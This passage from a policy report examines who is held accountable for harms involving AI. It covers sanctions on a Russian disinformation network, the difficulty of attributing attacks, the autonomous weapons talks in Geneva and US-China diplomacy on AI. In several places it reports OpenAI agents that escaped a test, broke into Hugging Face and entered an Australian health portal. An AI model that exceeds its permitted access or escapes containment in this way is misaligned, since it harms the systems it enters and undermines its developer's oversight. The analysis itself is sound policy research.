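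The EU followed in July 2025, adding the Center to its own sanctions list, and Britain sanctioned it that December. The same month, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer now in Moscow, whom it linked to the same disinformation network, known to researchers as Storm-1516. Germany also summoned the Russian ambassador that month over the network's attempts to influence Germany's February 2025 election with fake videos and invented witnesses.

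There is little sign that the US Treasury's sanctions stopped the network. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and early March 2025, and the campaign against the German election continued after the sanctions. The organisation was also hard to disrupt because it had built its own server, partly so that foreign hosting companies could not cut it off.

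The sanctions may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many operations there would have been without them. They gave web hosts, payment companies and AI developers a legal reason to refuse the network's business, which may have made its work slower or more expensive. Naming the organisation probably also helped European governments build their own cases. But a sanction that deprives the GRU of one supplier gives the Russian government little reason to stop, particularly since Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine.

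### Proving who did it

The hardest problem in the two 2026 cases was identifying who was responsible, and OpenAI solved it by coming forward. Hugging Face had detected its intruder five days earlier, while Australia noticed nothing for 83 days. At Albanese's press conference, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the breach. The question was sensible because a program probing a government health system looks much like the work of a foreign intelligence service. If Australia had found the intrusion on its own during a crisis with China, it might easily have blamed the wrong country.

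AI also makes some traditional clues less reliable. Investigators have often relied on an attacker's working hours, language mistakes and habits in writing code. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular government carried out an attack. It then finds a clue that appears in 90 per cent of that government's operations and 20 per cent of everyone else's. The probability should rise to 66 per cent:

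(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

An AI agent can work all night and imitate any style, so other attackers could fake the clue more easily. If the clue appeared in half of those attackers' operations, finding it would raise the probability to only 44 per cent. An agency could reasonably keep investigating at either figure, but neither would justify a countermeasure.

Commercial AI can also make attribution easier. The hackers in the Claude case left records of their instructions with an American company, and those records may be better evidence of intent than anything on a victim's server. But this works only if attackers use a model run by a company that keeps records and is willing to look at them. A capable intelligence service can download an open model and run it on its own machines. As open models improve, the best-resourced attackers will have less need than others to use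 a company that keeps records.

Even when a company admits to an incident, it controls most of the evidence. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports OpenAI's description of agents that "interacted" with the sites in unexpected ways, whereas CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) states more directly that they accessed data. FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI called the Hugging Face breakout "an unprecedented cyber incident". An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal a month earlier. OpenAI may not have known that yet, since it found the intrusion in a later review of billions of agent runs, and the two incidents differed in scale. But a developer's honest account can still turn out to be incomplete. Toby Walsh, an AI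 researcher at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that Australia was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening.

Disinformation poses a different problem, because the person who posts a fake video may have no visible connection to whoever ordered it. The Treasury could name the GRU as the funder of a particular server, a detail that probably came from secret intelligence and that few countries could have discovered. Australia has a capable cyber agency and shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but a poorer country with the same intrusion might have to rely on the developer, or on whatever a larger state chose to share.

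Public attribution favours states with strong intelligence services. They can expose their rivals' operations and keep quiet about their own and their allies', so a list of public accusations doesn't reliably show which states use AI to do harm. They can also stop looking for foreign operations, as when, in 2025, the Trump administration disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. An international investigative body like that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would give weaker states another source of evidence, though it would need access to companies' records to add much.

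### The four cases compared

| Case | Rule | Facts | Link to a state | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | National hacking laws, with no clear dispute between states | Strong, from the victim and OpenAI's admission | The United States as the developer's home, with no sign that it directed the agents | Security repairs, a proposed US law and a private lawsuit |
| Australian portal, 2026 | Due diligence, but its application is doubtful and the harm was small | Strong, though largely dependent on OpenAI | The same as for Hugging Face | An apology from OpenAI and planned Australian laws |
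| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Disputed, because espionage is not generally unlawful | Moderate, mostly from Anthropic | China as the alleged sponsor, which it denies | Closed accounts |
| Disinformation, 2024 | Disputed between states, but clear under US sanctions law | Detailed, though much of the evidence is secret | Russia through the GRU, which it denies | US, EU and British sanctions |

The disinformation case comes closest to holding a state accountable, because the United States identified another state's agency and penalised its supplier. However, the United States acted as both investigator and judge under its own law. No state faced consequences for the two incidents with the clearest facts, which suggests that better evidence alone would not be enough. A government also needs a rule that plainly covers what happened and a reason to confront the state concerned.

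Four cases are too few to show how often states will be held to account. None led a state to pay compensation, but even if one incident in three normally did, four incidents would produce no payments about 20 per cent of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, because the public learned of them when a company confessed or a government decided to accuse someone. Most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI warned have not given their own accounts.

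The cases were also mild, and none is known to have killed anyone or wrecked infrastructure. Australia could treat the loss of some health statistics as a matter for a company and the Australian parliament, but that would have been much harder if an American AI agent had shut down Australian hospitals.

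## What governments have agreed to and refused

Governments' longest-running negotiations about AI concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add separate protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. They decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

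Under the CCW's consensus rule, any member can block a decision. If each of the 128 governments were 99 per cent likely to accept a proposal and decided independently, the proposal would still fail about 72 per cent of the time. In practice, governments influence one another and small states rarely hold out alone, but a powerful state can do so with few consequences.

In 2019 the members, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 of 2025 similarly stresses the role of humans in the use of force. These statements make it awkward for a government to blame its software for an unlawful attack. But they are not legally binding, and the general law of state responsibility already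 leads to the same result. They also leave open how anyone would find out what a weapon had done.

In 2023 the expert group received the more ambitious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant writing down what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to do it.

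### Responsibility in the draft text

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the expert group's draft as of December 2025. Its final part deals with responsibility. The table compares the draft with the four parts of accountability.

| Part | What the draft provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A ban on using weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires | Most limits that would go beyond existing law |
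| Facts | Each state must have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents | Outside investigators, and a victim's right to see the findings |
| Link to a state | States and individuals stay responsible for their decisions about these weapons | A way to prove whose weapon it was |
| Consequence | The state itself takes "appropriate action" | Compensation and penalties between states |

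The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. If State A's autonomous drone destroyed such a bus in State B after the soldiers had left, the draft would require State A to investigate its own drone and decide for itself what to do. State B could claim reparation under the general law, as it can now, but the draft would not entitle it to see the drone's records.

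One clause goes further, requiring states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction or on their territory. This is close to due diligence, and it would cover a private company or militia as well as an army.

### What the experts cut in the last week

The group finished its work in Geneva between 31 August and 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session, records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explaining some late changes. He had removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" would have weakened duties that states already have.

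Austria regretted the loss of this paragraph, which it said dealt with manufacturing. Under the matching provision in the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. Without the paragraph, the text does less to stop a state from building or selling such a weapon.

The chair also shortened a later paragraph to avoid interfering in countries' "internal matters". Judging by its place in the text, this was probably the paragraph on the duty to investigate incidents. France afterwards listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects that needed more work.

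In August, before these cuts, the ICRC had listed the manufacturing paragraph among the provisions that had to stay. It had also pointed out that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike these, a bus that is a military target when the weapon is programmed may no longer be one when it attacks. The ICRC still thought the draft good enough to start negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes the same view of the final text.

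The text's definition should help with accountability. The chair put on record that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on the system's intended purpose. A government therefore could not exclude a weapon from the definition by claiming that it had always meant to keep a person in charge. Outsiders can test capability more easily than intention, although a software update can quickly change a system's capability.

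On the last evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus. Shortly before, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" only reflected duties a state already had. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the report published by EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Turkey's statement makes that a fair question.

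### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with this text at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on "an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Two years earlier, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed the General Assembly's resolution on the subject.

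Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days and a draft protocol by the end of 2027.

Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision will presumably need consensus too, so the same governments could block a binding protocol.

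Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners described the outcome as the lowest common denominator. Each description is partly right. The experts may now write an actual instrument rather than only its "elements", but no government has promised to be bound by it. A protocol agreed in late 2028 could hardly take effect before 2029, because 20 states must accept it and then wait six months.

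The counts of supporters measure different things. The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and the figures of 130 and 76 come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

| Number of states | What they supported | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | A UN resolution for negotiations on "an instrument", with no stated legal form | October 2026 |
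| 130 | A legally binding instrument, in general terms and at any time since monitoring began | By September 2026 |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one | November 2026 |
| 76 | Negotiations based on the experts' text | By September 2026 |

Support mostly shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The three lower figures also come from campaigners, who have some reason to count generously. Opposition is more common among the states most active in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' meeting in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position, according to Automated Decision Research. In the October vote, by contrast, fewer than 3 per cent of those voting or abstaining were opposed.

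### Arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of regulating autonomous weapons say governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, not automated ones. For example, a soldier can recognise an enemy who is trying to surrender, while a machine might not. The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating those laws. It also worries that armed groups, criminals and police forces would acquire the weapons once armies had them. Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way.

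Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions" and said each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States prefers voluntary norms. India supports more discussion but does not want rules to hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology.

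China's position is less clear. It welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. However, its definition that year covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once started, which few armies would want.

The opponents are right that existing law applies, but their own statements suggest that it isn't enough. The American delegate told the September meeting that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. If that is still unclear after more than ten years of expert talks, the rules give commanders little guidance, and victims will struggle to prove that anyone broke them. The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians may prove correct for some systems. That would be a reason to permit them, but it is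 a weak argument against banning weapons with unpredictable effects.

The supporters' case is also weak on verification. The December draft contains no inspections, and Harack and colleagues rate the available methods for checking detailed rules on AI weapons as very limited. A protocol would therefore depend on governments' good faith, at least until a weapon failed in public. After such a failure, the protocol could still help, because a state that had accepted a precise rule would have less room to dispute what the law required.

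### Leaving the consensus rule behind

The 163 governments could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of a landmine ban left that convention's talks in the 1990s and completed their own treaty in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster bombs in 2008. Neither treaty needed the consent of the United States or Russia, which have not joined them.

A treaty of this kind can influence states that stay outside it by making a weapon disreputable, but it cannot hold them legally accountable. Its members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia. Autonomous weapons are probably harder to stigmatise than landmines, since a country facing a larger army may see them as its best defence.

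Several governments would rather continue the talks in Geneva. South Africa, which wants a binding instrument, warned against moving them because the CCW includes the military powers alongside other states. Panama, by contrast, doubted the value of repeating the last ten years of discussion and suggested that the group cut its meetings to five days a year if it received no mandate to negotiate.

Even non-binding proposals can fail to win broad agreement. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding list of principles. The United States and China were among those that declined.

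### Frontier AI at the United Nations

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Neither document is binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention would be binding, but it excludes national defence.

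Interest has since risen sharply. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it.

On 23 September, during that session, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. The incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia had made the subject hard to avoid.

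France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the UN Security Council's responsibility for international peace. This matters because the Council can make binding decisions about threats to peace.

The United States rejected any move towards global governance of AI, while China has called for several years for AI governance centred on the UN. China's general support commits it to very little, because it has a veto in the Security Council and has not offered to accept a specific limit on its own models. Other governments therefore have a clearer idea of the American position than of the Chinese one.

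The UN's other new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The EU asked for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom.

More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Only governments gave their top ranking to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

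Governments may still care about safety, since a ranking does not show how far apart the first and second choices were. But the result makes sense given who owns the technology. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Most of the other 191 governments are more likely to worry about going without AI than about being held accountable for it.

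This suggests a possible bargain in which a treaty would offer poorer countries computing power and training in return for accepting common safety rules. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounced nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear power, and Belfield's proposed AI agency would similarly share the benefits of AI. The bargain would match what poorer countries' governments have asked for, but it would do less to persuade the two countries that would supply most of the help.

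The Scientific Panel has 40 members, with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Panel warned in its first report that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That protects the Panel's credibility, but it also lets governments praise the report without acting on it.

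The two bodies also have short mandates. The Panel's lasts three years, and the Dialogue is currently authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

### Rival groups of countries

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, which is close to what governments said in the UN consultation that they wanted.

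Participants in a Brookings discussion that month were sceptical of the organisation. They noted that it had no Western signatories and few African ones, and saw it more as a display than as a source of clear commitments. The discussion was anonymous and held at an American institution, so it may not reflect how governments in Asia or Latin America see the organisation. Still, Tanner and colleagues report nothing about the organisation that would let one member hold another responsible for harm.

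The same is true of the American alternative. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of economic growth through AI. It came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Both powers can evidently attract about 30 governments by promising technology or trade, but neither has tried asking those governments to accept inspections or pay for damage.

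### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The United States and China have made a few statements on AI together, but these are easy to overstate. Both governments have put some of them in writing, while others rest on one official's account of a conversation.

| Date | Content | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
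| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The United States, in an announcement after a summit |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | President Trump, who gave no details |
| November 2026 | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China, in its account of the same meeting |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent |

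The 2024 statement is the firmest of these because both governments wrote down the same promise. It is still a political commitment that required neither country to give up much, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the September arrangement. An incident channel could help establish facts. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington could tell Beijing, before it decided how to respond, that the US government had not ordered the intrusion. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and their navies kept using it through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

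However, a communication channel works only if the other government answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident might develop faster than the balloon incident did, and each government would also have to trust what the other told it.

The November statements are the weakest. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports Trump's remark about guardrails and the Chinese wording from the talks in Shenzhen. The two are compatible but not the same. Bessent's version goes furthest, but it appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

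If both leaders did agree that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, it is odd that the United States opposed a mandate for a binding treaty at the Geneva talks that same month. The two positions are consistent if "involved" means only that an officer switches the weapon on, but then the agreement would permit nearly every autonomous weapon under discussion in Geneva. Other governments cannot hold either country to the promise until someone writes down what the leaders meant.

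### Whether it takes a crisis

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that only a crisis will bring rapid progress. If so, the slow pace in Geneva and New York is unsurprising, and campaigns such as the call for AI red lines by the end of 2026 were always likely to miss their deadlines.

Governments have sometimes agreed on nuclear rules soon after a crisis or accident. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a ban on most nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to notify others of nuclear accidents.

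But after Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly only on easier matters, such as reporting accidents. Paying for an accident is far more expensive, and governments did not revise the main worldwide convention on nuclear liability until 1997. The AI scares of 2026 have followed the same pattern so far. Within about two months of the Hugging Face disclosure, the Security Council had met and the United States had announced an incident channel with China, but neither country had accepted a limit on its models.

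Some crises do not lead to quick agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Even then they postponed the hardest question, which was how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The first plan for international control of nuclear energy failed even though the bombing of Hiroshima had clearly shown the danger.

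Governments have also agreed on rules quickly without a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty on outer space in June 1966, and by December the General Assembly had endorsed a joint text that banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither country was keen to put them there. The ban on blinding lasers also came before any army had used them widely. Governments can agree quickly if a rule requires them to give up little, and a crisis helps by making them willing to give up more.

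Waiting for an AI disaster before negotiating is also risky. Governments might disagree about who caused it, or decide that they should build stronger systems before their rivals did. A disaster as bad as the one MIRI fears might leave no survivors to negotiate.

Governments can make better use of a crisis if they already have a text to work from. After Chernobyl, negotiators could draw on guidelines for reporting cross-border accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985. If an autonomous weapon caused a massacre in 2028, governments would have an almost finished text, but if a frontier model caused one, they would have only drafts by researchers and campaigners, none of them negotiated by governments.
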